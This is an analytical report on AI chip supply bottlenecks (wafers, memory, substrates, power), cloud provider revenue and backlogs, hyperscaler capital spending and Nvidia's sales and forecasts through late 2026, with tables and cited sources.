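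Nvidia has agreed to pay the substrate makers Ibiden (Japan), Samsung Electro-Mechanics (South Korea) and Unimicron (Taiwan) in advance, with the goal of raising their capacity to 2.5 times its current level within three years. Unimicron will use the money to expand a plant in Hsinchu, where new production should begin in the second quarter of 2027 and reach full output by mid-2028. Nvidia is reportedly negotiating with four more suppliers, including AT&S in Austria. AMD has also invested in expanding its supply chain, prioritizing substrates, packaging and testing.

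Growth of 2.5 times in three years averages 36% a year, while TSMC's packaging capacity will probably grow by at least half in 2027. If other substrate makers don't expand faster than Nvidia's three partners, a shortage of substrates could limit output from packaging lines that are otherwise ready. Wang notes that the manufacturers are spreading new capacity among several customers, including Intel and Broadcom, so that a fall in one company's orders won't leave plants idle.

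Advance payments also affect who gets the existing supply. TrendForce reported in April that Nvidia had secured T-glass, substrates, wafers and memory early. Google had been slower to secure some components, and the resulting shortages limited its growth.

### Electricity and finished buildings

A new data centre needs a grid connection and transformers that lower the grid's voltage, and some developers also install turbines to generate their own electricity. If any of these is delayed, finished chips sit unused.

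At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, the 600,000 3 nm wafers TSMC makes for AI in 2026 would yield chips that need roughly 11 gigawatts of power, and Blackwell chips add to that. If AI's share of 3 nm output rises to 86% in 2027, the chips made that year would need at least 16 gigawatts, even if total 3 nm output doesn't increase.

That is a lot compared with the power all AI computing worldwide uses now, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts at tens of gigawatts. The increase could be smaller than the wafer count implies, because some new chips will replace old ones and use the power those chips drew, and because other designs may need more wafers per gigawatt than Rubin.

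So far the largest data centres have got their power quickly. Epoch AI finds that they go from empty land to operation in under two years, which is faster than most chip factories. Since mid-2024, the power capacity of the largest site has grown 2.3-fold a year and the computing capacity of the largest site has grown 3.3-fold, so developers are getting about 40% more computing from each watt every year. However, these developers have the most money and the best sites, and smaller companies may have to wait longer for a grid connection.

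Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the BG2 podcast in late 2025 that he had chips he could not plug in because he lacked buildings with power. Microsoft is one of the largest buyers of AI chips, but its experience alone doesn't show how common the problem was.

TSMC has found little sign that electricity is limiting its customers. In January 2026 it told analysts that the large cloud companies had planned their electricity supply five or six years earlier and that its own wafers were the main bottleneck, according to *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese record of the call. In October, after sending staff to check on construction and power at American data centres, TSMC said the cloud companies were well prepared. TSMC has an interest in reassuring investors about demand, but it could also lose billions if it builds factories for chips that customers don't have the power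 to run.

Chiam and colleagues found in March that prices for renting H100-generation GPUs were still rising and that smaller cloud companies had no spare clusters. Working chips were therefore scarce, but rental prices can't show whether the cause was a shortage of chips or of electricity, because either would raise them.

### What is likely to run short first

Chips will probably be scarcer than electricity in 2027. Statements from TSMC and from the buyers CNAS interviewed support this, and the buyers have no reason to exaggerate a chip shortage. The first new 3 nm factory will add little output before the second half of the year, and the machines ASML ships in 2027 will mostly affect output in 2028. Packaging is less likely to be the main limit, since TSMC plans its packaging capacity to match the number of wafers it expects to have.

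It is harder to say whether wafers or memory will limit AI chip production more. Each new chip needs more HBM, and Chiam and colleagues warn that if phone makers give up wafers, AI chip designers will quickly run into the memory shortage. But their figures imply that HBM uses only about a quarter of all DRAM wafers, so AI companies can still get more by paying more. At 3 nm, they will have almost no other buyers left to outbid. The wafer shortage may therefore limit the number of AI chips in 2027 more than the memory shortage does, though the memory shortage may raise their price more.

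The evidence for 2028 is more evenly balanced. TSMC should have four new 3 nm factories in production by the end of the year, and phone makers will have moved more of their chips to 2 nm, where TSMC plans to more than double its yearly capacity in 2027. But Fouquet said in ASML's *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) that ASML's customers expect their own supply to fall short of demand until at least 2028. Substrates could also delay packages even when wafers are available. If TSMC's factories open on time, the new chips will need more power each year, and electricity could become the main limit in 2028, especially where the grid is already full.

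Companies will not all face the same limit. Chips are easy to ship to wherever there is power, so a crowded grid mainly hurts companies whose data centers depend on it. A company with spare electricity may still be waiting for chips in 2028 if it has no long-term contracts for wafers or memory. Competitors with secure chip supplies may be delayed by a shortage of electrical transformers instead.

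## Cloud computing growth and spending, 2024 to 2026

Customers spent twice as much on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 as in the same quarter of 2024. The large cloud companies would probably have grown faster with more chips. Their spending on expansion has risen much faster than their income. Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, now spend more on data centres and other long-lived assets than their businesses generate in cash.

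### Revenue at the three largest cloud companies

The table gives the figures for July to September 2026. The annual rate is the quarter's revenue multiplied by four.

| | Revenue | A year earlier | Growth | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | $46.0 billion | $33.0 billion | 39% | $184 billion |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2 billion | $22.4 billion | 48% | $133 billion |
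| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | $15.2 billion | 103% | $123 billion |

Growth has accelerated at AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. AWS has grown faster in each of the last six quarters, according to 鲍. Azure grew 43% in the quarter before, and Google Cloud grew 82%, Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Google Cloud grew 34% a year earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion*.

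The three companies include different products in their cloud revenue. AWS sells mostly infrastructure and platforms. Azure is Microsoft's equivalent, and Microsoft first reported Azure's quarterly revenue in October 2026, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026). The $63.9 billion reported for "Microsoft Cloud" in Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results also includes the office software Microsoft 365, and that total grew by only 30%.

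Google Cloud's revenue also includes office software and complete TPU systems, which Google now sells to customers for their own data centres. These sales were "a meaningful contributor" to growth, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). A company usually records revenue from selling a machine when it delivers the machine, but records revenue from renting it out over several years. Google Cloud's growth therefore looks faster compared with Amazon's than it would if Google only rented out its chips. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said growth without the TPU systems was also very strong, but gave no number.

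### The whole market

Synergy Research Group's totals cover infrastructure, platforms and hosted private clouds.

| Quarter | Spending worldwide | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | $84 billion | 23% |
| Q2 2025 | almost $99 billion | 25% |
| Q3 2025 | $106.9 billion | about 27% |
| Q1 2026 | $128.6 billion | – |
| Q2 2026 | $143 billion | 43% |
| Q3 2026 | $168 billion | 55% |

The first figure comes from Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3* (2024), and those for early 2026 come from ServerNews' *Рынок облачных услуг во II квартале показал самый высокий темп роста* (2026). Growth averaged 19% in 2023, according to Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Nears $100 Billion Milestone*. In the third quarter of 2025, spending rose by $7.5 billion from the previous quarter, which Synergy Research Group called the biggest quarterly increase ever. In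 the third quarter of 2026, it rose by $25 billion. Customers spent about $560 billion in the year to September 2026.

Synergy estimates that Google has 16% of the market, or about $27 billion. That is almost $4 billion less than the revenue Google reported for Google Cloud. The difference could easily be office software and TPU hardware that Google counts and Synergy doesn't.

The total may also count some computing twice. Anthropic rents most of its chips from cloud companies and sells access to its models, and Synergy now lists it as a cloud provider with 2% of the market. If Synergy includes both what Anthropic's customers pay and what Anthropic pays Amazon, it counts revenue from the same chips twice. Anthropic's share is small, so this could explain only a little of the 55% growth.

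### Evidence that supply limited growth

All the large cloud companies say they can't meet demand. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said AWS capacity is booked for 2026 and most of 2027 (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon earnings preview*). In October he told investors that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers take the capacity almost as fast (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). At that rate, Amazon would install about 2.3 million chips a year.

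Cloud companies benefit from blaming their growth rates on a shortage, because it lets them avoid admitting any weakness in demand and justifies more spending. Their actions are better evidence of a shortage than their statements. Google, which designs its own chips and runs one of the world's largest clouds, rents computing capacity from SpaceX, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It would have little reason to do so if it had enough of its own.

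In Microsoft's latest quarter, some computing capacity it had ordered from other companies arrived late, so it spent less than planned. But its engineers got more work out of the GPUs, CPUs and storage it already had. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company sold the freed capacity through Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, and that prices for using the best models were higher than expected, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Azure grew 48%, above the 44.8% analysts had forecast, a difference of about $700 million.

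If demand had been the limit, Microsoft would have had to leave the extra capacity idle or sell it for less. Hood's explanation is still the company's own account, and one quarter is a small sample.

Rising profit margins also suggest a shortage. AWS's operating margin rose from 35% to 39% in a year, and Google Cloud's rose from 24% to 36%. Companies that compete for customers usually cut prices, which lowers margins. But a growing company can also spread its fixed costs over more sales, so rising margins alone don't prove a shortage.

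Chip rental prices should be the most direct measure because they respond within weeks. An old chip normally loses value when a better one appears. The B200 is more than twice as fast as the H100, so if both were plentiful, an H100 should rent for less than half the price of a B200. Yet Chiam and colleagues found that rents for H100-generation GPUs were still rising in March 2026, about three and a half years after the chip's release.

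That makes a lack of demand very unlikely, at least for early 2026. However, published prices mostly reflect short rentals of small clusters, while the largest customers sign multi-year contracts at prices they don't disclose. Synergy Research Group found that revenue from renting out GPUs was growing by over 200% a year in late 2025, but this doesn't show how prices changed, because revenue can triple at the same price if three times as many chips are available.

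The evidence that supply limited cloud growth is strong for 2026 but weaker for 2024 and most of 2025, when the market grew by 23% to 27% a year and AI made up a smaller part of it. Growth could accelerate during a shortage because a company that can rent out every chip it installs grows as fast as its suppliers deliver, and deliveries sped up.

### Backlogs and the customers behind them

A cloud company's backlog is the value of signed contracts for services it hasn't delivered yet. AWS had a backlog of $578 billion in September 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Microsoft had $677 billion, up 73%, but that includes all its contracts with business customers, including those for office software. Google Cloud's backlog was about 3.7 trillion yuan, according to the headline of 王 (2026), *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜！新季度云收入大涨103%，订单堆到3.7万亿*. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is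 roughly $530 billion, compared with $155 billion a year earlier.

AWS's backlog equals about three years of revenue at the current rate, or a little over two years if revenue grows 40% a year. A backlog that large shows customers expect to need much more computing and have promised to pay for it. It doesn't show whether capacity is short today, because a customer may sign now for a data centre that opens in 2028. Backlogs also grow when contracts get longer, even if customers don't want more computing per year.

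A few very large contracts can dominate these totals. New orders from Microsoft's business customers fell 12% in the latest quarter, mainly because the same quarter of 2025 included one huge Azure order. AI developers are the most likely source of contracts this large. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and instead rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The $50 billion equals about 9% of all customer spending on cloud infrastructure in the past year.

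By a rough calculation, OpenAI and Anthropic could account for a large share of the three companies' combined backlog of $1.8 trillion. At the end of 2025, Anthropic used about two thirds as much computing capacity as OpenAI. If it pays similar prices, the two together spend about $84 billion a year. Five-year contracts at that level would come to $420 billion, almost a quarter of the backlog. If both developers signed contracts expecting to need twice as much capacity soon, the share is nearly half. Some of their contracts are with other providers, so the true share could be lower.

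The backlog therefore depends on these customers' ability to pay. Both developers' revenue is growing quickly, but they have promised to spend money they haven't earned yet. The cloud companies are also investors in these developers. Amazon (2026) recorded a $9.5 billion gain on its stake in Anthropic in one quarter of 2025, and Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI. Some of the money they invest comes back as cloud revenue, so if a developer got into trouble, the cloud companies' sales and investments would suffer at the same time.

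### Specialised renters of AI chips

CoreWeave, one of the neoclouds that mainly rent out AI chips, had almost no cloud revenue in 2023. In 2025 it was earning well over $1 billion a quarter, according to Synergy Research Group. Haranas reports that it had 2% of the market in the third quarter of 2026, or between $2.5 billion and $4.2 billion after allowing for rounding.

SpaceX reached 3% after acquiring xAI and its data centres. xAI built them to train its own models, and SpaceX now rents part of the capacity to competitors, including Anthropic. Oracle is older and sells many other services, but it has grown in a similar way. Its total cloud revenue, including software, rose 62% to $11.6 billion in its latest reported quarter.

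Neoclouds serve customers who can't get enough capacity from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and they also supply the large cloud companies. They buy chips from the same factories as everyone else, so they don't increase the total supply. They can only put chips to use sooner, by finding a building with power before a competitor does. While chips are scarce, most of a neocloud's growth comes at the expense of other buyers.

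Neoclouds, which mostly rent out chips, would be the first to suffer if supply caught up with demand. John Dinsdale, chief analyst at Synergy, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit, and some to merge. A large cloud company can use spare GPUs for its own products, while a neocloud has to find another customer, probably at a lower price.

### Capital expenditure

Capital expenditure (capex) is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and servers. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* combines company reports with analysts' average forecasts. Its 2026 figure still includes an estimate for the last months of the year.

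| Year | Hyperscalers' capex | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $154 billion | – |
| 2024 | $241 billion | 56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 73% |
| 2026 | $777 billion | 87% |
| 2027 (forecast) | about $1.1 trillion | about 42% |
| 2028 (forecast) | $1.2 trillion | about 9% |
| 2029 (forecast) | $1.1 trillion | about −8% |
| 2030 (forecast) | $1.2 trillion | about 9% |

Forecasters kept underestimating capital spending for 2026. In December 2025, IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) reported that most forecasters expected the five largest companies to spend over $600 billion, about three quarters of it on AI. A separate average of analysts' forecasts rose from $485 billion in January 2026 to $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026). These totals differ partly because they cover different companies or use fiscal years, but they all rose.

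Amazon raised its planned spending for 2026 from $200 billion to $220 billion, compared with $128 billion in 2025. The plan includes robots and satellites as well as data centres. Alphabet expects to spend $200 billion. Yicai puts Microsoft's 2026 spending at about $170 billion without saying whether this means the calendar year or the fiscal year that began in July. The calendar year is more likely. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion from July to September and expects to spend over $50 billion in the following quarter, so spending would have to fall sharply in the first half of 2027 for the fiscal-year total to be $170 billion.

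Companies have said little about 2027. Amazon expects its capex to rise significantly. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) says Alphabet's will reach $300 billion, but that number may come from analysts, since Alphabet's finance chief said she would give details next quarter. Alphabet's latest filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some of which run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). The total equals about two years of Alphabet's revenue.

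Capex also overstates how much computing capacity the companies are adding. About three quarters of Microsoft's spending went on short-lived equipment, mainly CPUs and GPUs, and Hood said higher memory prices were part of the cost. As a hypothetical example, if memory made up a fifth of a server's cost and its price tripled, the same number of servers would cost 40% more. Some of the 87% growth in 2026 therefore came from higher prices rather than added capacity.

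### Spending more than the business brings in

Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business generates before investment. Free cash flow is what remains after subtracting capex. If it is negative, the company has to use its savings, borrow or sell new shares.

In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated from quarterly company filings that the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had grown about 70% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, while their operating cash flow had grown about 23% a year. If both trends continued, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash flow trend earlier moved this date to between the second and fourth quarters, and adjusting for seasonality delayed it by about one quarter.

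The investment bank Jefferies reached a similar result, forecasting in May that capex would equal 92% of the large American cloud companies' operating cash flow in 2026, up from 41% in 2023, according to New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). At Epoch AI's growth rates, the ratio of capex to cash flow rises about 38% a year (1.70 ÷ 1.23 = 1.38). If the ratio was 92% in the middle of 2026, it would reach 100% around the start of October.

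| Company | When capex would exceed cash flow, by Epoch AI's trend | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | before June 2026 | already so when Epoch AI published |
| Amazon | around June 2026 | free cash flow of −$42.4 billion over the year to September |
| Alphabet | around the first quarter of 2027 | negative from the second quarter of 2026 |
| Meta | around the third quarter of 2027 | – |
| Microsoft | around the third quarter of 2028 | – |

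Amazon's capex overtook its operating cash flow about when expected. Its free cash flow over the previous twelve months was still slightly positive in March, at $1.2 billion. By September its operating cash flow for the year had grown 29% to $168.3 billion, faster than the group trend, but its capex had grown much more. Alphabet's capex overtook its operating cash flow about three quarters earlier than expected, and its free cash flow was −$5.9 billion in the second quarter and −$9.1 billion in the third.

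It is less certain whether the five companies moved into a combined shortfall in the third quarter. Amazon's shortfall averaged more than $10 billion a quarter over the past year, and Alphabet's was $9 billion, so Microsoft, Meta and Oracle would have needed a combined surplus of about $20 billion to offset them. This is possible because Microsoft's cash capex of $39.4 billion was 14% below analysts' expectations. The five companies' combined surplus or shortfall was probably close to zero, as Epoch AI had projected.

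The companies can have negative free cash flow and still be profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a server over the years in which the company uses it. A $10 billion purchase that lasts five years lowers profit by $2 billion a year, although the company pays the full amount up front. Amazon reported the highest operating margin in its history in the same quarter. The purchases will lower profits in later years, and if AI services then earn less than expected, the companies can't undo them.

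Amazon, Alphabet and the others are raising money through debt, new shares and large leases, according to FactSet (2026). In June, Alphabet announced that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway. Independent analyst Luke Lango called the situation "a 'how do we pay for it' problem" rather than a lack of demand. In August, Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing for the leading AI developers. AI shares have fallen since then, which makes selling new shares more expensive.

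### Forecasts to 2030

IDC forecasts that public cloud spending, including software, will double by 2029, which implies growth of about 26% a year from 2026. If software makes up 55% of the total in 2026 and grows 15% a year, infrastructure and platforms would have to grow about 37% a year to reach IDC's total. The market that Synergy tracks, which covers roughly these two layers, is growing by 55%, so IDC's forecast could come true even if that growth slowed considerably.

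Gartner's forecast that infrastructure spending would grow 29% in 2026 already looks low, because AWS, Azure and Google Cloud have all been growing faster than that. Their revenue also includes platforms, so the forecast could still be right if infrastructure grew much more slowly than the rest, but the shortage of AI chips to rent makes that unlikely.

Amazon has the most ambitious forecast for a single company. Jassy expects AWS to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and to reach $1 trillion in yearly revenue within five to ten years. Two years of 40% growth would take AWS from an annual rate of $184 billion to about $361 billion in late 2028. It would then need to grow 40% a year for three more years to reach $1 trillion by 2031, or 14% a year to reach it by 2036. The two-year forecast is therefore harder to meet than the $1 trillion target, unless Amazon means to reach that target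 by 2031.

Capex forecasts give a rough check on all of these. If equipment lasts five years, the hyperscalers bought what they use now with their capex from 2022 to 2026, which totals $1.75 trillion. By Vanguard's figures, their capex from 2026 to 2030 will total $5.4 trillion, about three times as much. If cloud revenue grew in line with this investment, it would rise 32% a year. That is enough for IDC's forecast, but not for AWS to reach $1 trillion in revenue by 2031 unless Amazon gains market share or earns more from each dollar it invests. Better chips would increase the revenue from each dollar invested, but higher memory prices would reduce it.

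Under the same forecasts, the strain on cash could be short. If operating cash flow equals capex in 2026, at $777 billion, and keeps growing 23% a year, it would fall about $140 billion short of capex in 2027 and $25 billion short in 2028, then exceed it by almost $350 billion in 2029. This depends on capex levelling off after 2027, as analysts expect. If capex instead grew another 40% in 2028, the shortfall that year would be about $360 billion. Morgan Stanley already forecast $1.2 trillion of cloud capex worldwide for 2027, according to a September headline from Yicai, and analysts' forecasts for 2026 rose by half in six months.

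These growth rates also depend on chip supply. TSMC's new 3 nm factories and the new memory factories will add little before late 2027, so AWS can grow 40% that year only if Amazon has already secured its supply or takes chips that others wanted. After that, the forecasts depend more on whether AI developers can earn or raise enough money to pay for the contracts in the backlog. While chips are scarce, a cloud provider could easily replace a customer that cancelled a large contract, but this could be much harder by 2029, when the chips from several years of expanded production have reached data centres.

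## AI chip sales and forecasts at the end of 2026

Nvidia's data centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. The company expects its total revenue to grow 75% in the next fiscal year. Across all AI chip designers, the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Sales are unlikely to fall in 2027, because buyers still want more chips than factories can make. Sales are less certain from 2028, when more factories open and some of Nvidia's customers will still need its help to finance their purchases.

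### Nvidia's results and forecast

Nvidia reported on 17 November that its total revenue had risen 20% from the previous quarter and 103% from a year earlier. The table also shows its supply commitments, the amounts it has promised to spend on components and manufacturing capacity.

| Quarter ending | Total revenue | Data centre revenue | Supply commitments at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | $51.2 billion | $50 billion |
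| January 2026 | $68.1 billion | $62.3 billion | – |
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | $75.2 billion | $119 billion |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $89.0 billion | $279 billion |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $107.6 billion | $390 billion |
| January 2027 (forecast) | $130 billion | – | – |

Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, brought in about $20 billion in its first quarter on sale (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). That is 19% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. Rubin racks are already running at CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius, but Nvidia did not say how many it had shipped or at what price (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*).

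Nvidia's revenue forecast for the January quarter, $130 billion plus or minus 3%, is 12% above its revenue in the October quarter. Because the January quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, weekly revenue would rise only 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. Nvidia had forecast $108 billion for the October quarter and took in 7% more. If it beats the new forecast by as much, weekly revenue will rise 12%.

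In August, Nvidia forecast a full year ahead for the first time, expecting revenue to grow 70% in fiscal 2028 (February 2027 to January 2028). The revenue forecast was $100 billion higher than analysts expected (Gerut, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*, 2026). Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, raised the growth forecast to 75% in November (Wheatley, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, 2026) and repeated it on 1 December (EconoTimes, *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return*, 2026).

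If Nvidia takes in $130 billion this quarter, its revenue for fiscal 2027 will be $424 billion, and 75% growth would bring the next year's to about $741 billion. Reaching that total would require average weekly revenue to grow about 18% a quarter from its current level. Quarterly revenue grew 18% and 20% in the last two quarters, so Nvidia is in effect forecasting another year at the same pace. The forecast for the current quarter excludes data centre processors sold to China.

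Nvidia has not yet filed the full quarterly report behind these figures. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company told regulators on 4 December that the filing would be late because it had found material weaknesses in its financial controls. Weak controls make errors harder to catch, but they are not evidence that the revenue figures are wrong. Nvidia's suppliers and customers have also reported rapid growth, so a large error in its sales seems unlikely.

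### What a supply commitment shows

Nvidia's supply commitments rose almost eightfold in a year, from $50.3 billion in its *Q3FY26 CFO Commentary*. A breakdown by year is available only for July, in Nvidia (2026), the company's last full report to regulators. Commitments then totaled $279 billion, of which $92 billion was due by January 2027, $87 billion in fiscal 2028, $88 billion in fiscal 2029 and $12 billion later. Most of the total was for memory and manufacturing facilities.

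Nvidia expects revenue of about $987 billion from August 2026 to January 2028. Production costs take about a quarter of its revenue, so it needs supplies worth about $247 billion. In July it had $32 billion of inventory and $179 billion of commitments for that period, which together cover 85% of the need. Some of the components will go into chips that it sells after that period, so the actual coverage was lower, but Nvidia had still reserved a large part of what it needs to meet its forecast. It has since added $111 billion of commitments.

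A reservation doesn't guarantee delivery. If a memory factory opens six months late, Nvidia will wait for its chips regardless of its contract. The dollar total of reservations also grows when components get more expensive.

Commitments also don't necessarily increase the world's output. While factories are full, commitments mainly affect which designer gets the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that Nvidia's buying keeps capacity from its rivals, and reports SemiAnalysis' finding that memory accounted for most of the latest increase in Nvidia's commitments. A commitment increases output only if it leads a supplier to build capacity it would not otherwise have built. Nvidia's advance payments to substrate makers are an example.

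The $530 billion in that headline covers much more than supplies. It matches the sum of the $422 billion of commitments of all kinds and the $108.5 billion of guarantees for customers in Nvidia's July report. Shilov gives a total of $540 billion for October, which probably leaves out the guarantees, because supply commitments alone had grown by $111 billion since July.

If demand falls, Nvidia may have to pay for components it can't use. When the US government restricted sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and supplies it had promised to buy. Its current purchase commitments equal about five quarters of operating income. Writing off a tenth of them would cost $39 billion, or half a quarter's operating income, which Nvidia could easily absorb. A deep slump would be far more dangerous because Nvidia's sales would shrink at the same time.

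Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust some agreements before it places firm orders, and it can put memory bought for one generation of chips into the next. This flexibility helps if customers delay purchases, but it helps less if they need fewer chips for several years. Tom's Hardware reports that Huang had apparently begun to question whether the strategy could last.

### Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei

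No other designer publishes figures that can be compared directly with Nvidia's.

| Company | Latest figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $107.6 billion of data centre revenue, including networking | August to October 2026 |
| Google | about 800,000 TPUs, equal to 2 million H100s | third quarter of 2026 |
| Amazon | one AI chip installed every 14 seconds, or about 570,000 a quarter | October 2026 |
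| AMD | $8.5 billion of data centre revenue, including CPUs | third quarter of 2026 |
| Huawei | roughly 6% of the world's AI chips | 2025 |

Google is growing fastest. Broadcom, which has Google's TPUs made, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter than in the second, and the total computing capacity shipped doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The average chip had the computing capacity of 2.5 H100s, compared with about 2.3 for a TPU v7. Some of the chips were therefore probably a newer, faster model, though rounding could also explain the difference.

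Nvidia sold roughly more than twice as much computing capacity as Google. If networking made up a fifth of Nvidia's data centre revenue and the rest came from B200s at $40,000 each, Nvidia sold about 2.2 million chips, equal to 5 million H100s. The capacity is probably higher, because Rubin chips are faster than B200s. If Amazon, AMD and Huawei together added another million H100-equivalents, Nvidia's share would be a little over 60%. Nvidia had over 66% of all the capacity sold by late 2025. This estimate is too rough to establish whether its share has fallen since then, but Google very probably gained on Nvidia in the third quarter, when Nvidia's data centre revenue rose only 21%.

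Google's share is smaller when measured by spending than by computing capacity, because Epoch AI values TPUs at what Google pays its suppliers, while the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's large profit.

Amazon's figure may include Nvidia GPUs installed for its cloud customers. If every chip were a Trainium2, a quarter's installations would be equivalent to about 380,000 H100s, and any newer Trainium3 chips would raise that total. Epoch AI has the least confidence in its estimates for Amazon, because it has to infer them from the size of data centres and a few analysts' reports. AMD's revenue from GPUs alone is less than 8% of Nvidia's data centre revenue.

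Huawei has little competition from Nvidia in China. The US government has licensed small shipments of H200s to China, but the Chinese government restricted purchases, and these sales made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the July quarter. Huawei struggles to make enough chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips.

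### How fast computing capacity is growing

Epoch AI has published two growth rates that seem to conflict. One is 3.3 times a year since 2022, and the other is 2.5 times a year since 2024. Both can be right, because capacity grew about sixfold in 2023. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years at 2.5 times gives

6 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 37.5

and the average yearly rate over those three years is the cube root of 37.5, or about 3.3. The longer the slower growth lasts, the lower the average since 2022 will be. With a third year at 2.5 times, it falls to 3.1.

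The surge in 2023 would be hard to repeat. Nvidia switched its production from the A100 to the H100, which is about three times as fast with 8-bit numbers. A complete switch would have tripled computing capacity with the same number of chips, so sixfold growth required only about twice as many chips. Nvidia was also starting from small numbers, and TSMC had idle wafer lines.

Part of the faster growth may also come from gaps in Epoch AI's data, which begins in 2022 for Nvidia, in 2023 for Google and in 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. If a total includes a company only from the year its data begins, that company's existing sales look like growth. The set of companies has not changed since 2024, so 2.5 times is the better starting point for a forecast.

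That rate is uncertain because the true value of a typical Epoch AI estimate could be about 1.5 times higher or lower. If the estimate for the third quarter of 2026 were 1.5 times too high and the one for early 2024 were correct, capacity would still have grown by a factor of about 2.1 a year.

### Why revenue, units and computing power grow at different rates

Revenue depends on the number of chips and their price, while computing capacity depends on the number of chips and their speed. In the third quarter, for example, the number of TPUs shipped grew by a factor of 1.65 and their average speed by a factor of 1.21, so the capacity shipped doubled.

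Chip revenue usually grows more slowly than the computing capacity sold because each generation of chips offers more computing per dollar. Nvidia's data centre revenue grew 2.1 times in the year to October. If the capacity it sold grew 2.5 times, as the industry's did, its revenue per unit of capacity fell by 16%.

Rated speed also leaves out memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI includes both in an index of how well chips handle inference. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while rated capacity grew 2.6-fold. Counting in H100-equivalents therefore understates how quickly AI companies' ability to serve their users has grown.

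Higher component costs could make revenue a poorer guide to computing capacity in 2027. Shilov reports that these costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028. If the price of computing rose 10%, revenue growth of 75% would mean only 59% more capacity than the year before. If the price fell 30%, the same revenue would buy 2.5 times as much capacity as the year before, enough to keep up with the trend.

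There is precedent for a 30% fall, as the price of computing on Nvidia's flagship chips fell about 38% a year between 2016 and 2022. But some of that came from using fewer bits per number, and a further switch from 8 bits to 4 doesn't count in H100-equivalents. To grow 2.5 times in 2027, Nvidia will probably need Rubin to be much cheaper per unit of capacity than Blackwell.

### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

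| Forecaster | What it covers | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | its own revenue, February 2027 to January 2028 | about $741 billion |
| Analysts' average | hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2027 | about $1.1 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley | cloud capital expenditure worldwide in 2027 | $1.2 trillion |
| Analysts' average | hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2030 | $1.2 trillion |
| AMD | accelerator market in 2030 | about $1.4 trillion |
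| Epoch AI's trend, if it continues | computing capacity sold in 2030 | 39 times as much as in 2026 |

The forecasts for 2027 are fairly consistent with each other. In the July quarter, hyperscalers provided 55% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. If that share holds, they will spend about $216 billion with Nvidia in fiscal 2027 and $380 billion in fiscal 2028, equal to 28% of their capital expenditure in 2026 and 34% of the forecast for 2027. Nvidia's share of their capital expenditure would therefore have to rise. This is plausible if Nvidia raises its prices, but it would leave less money for Google's and Amazon's own chips. If spending on those chips keeps growing too, the hyperscalers will probably have to spend more than the forecast $1.1 trillion.

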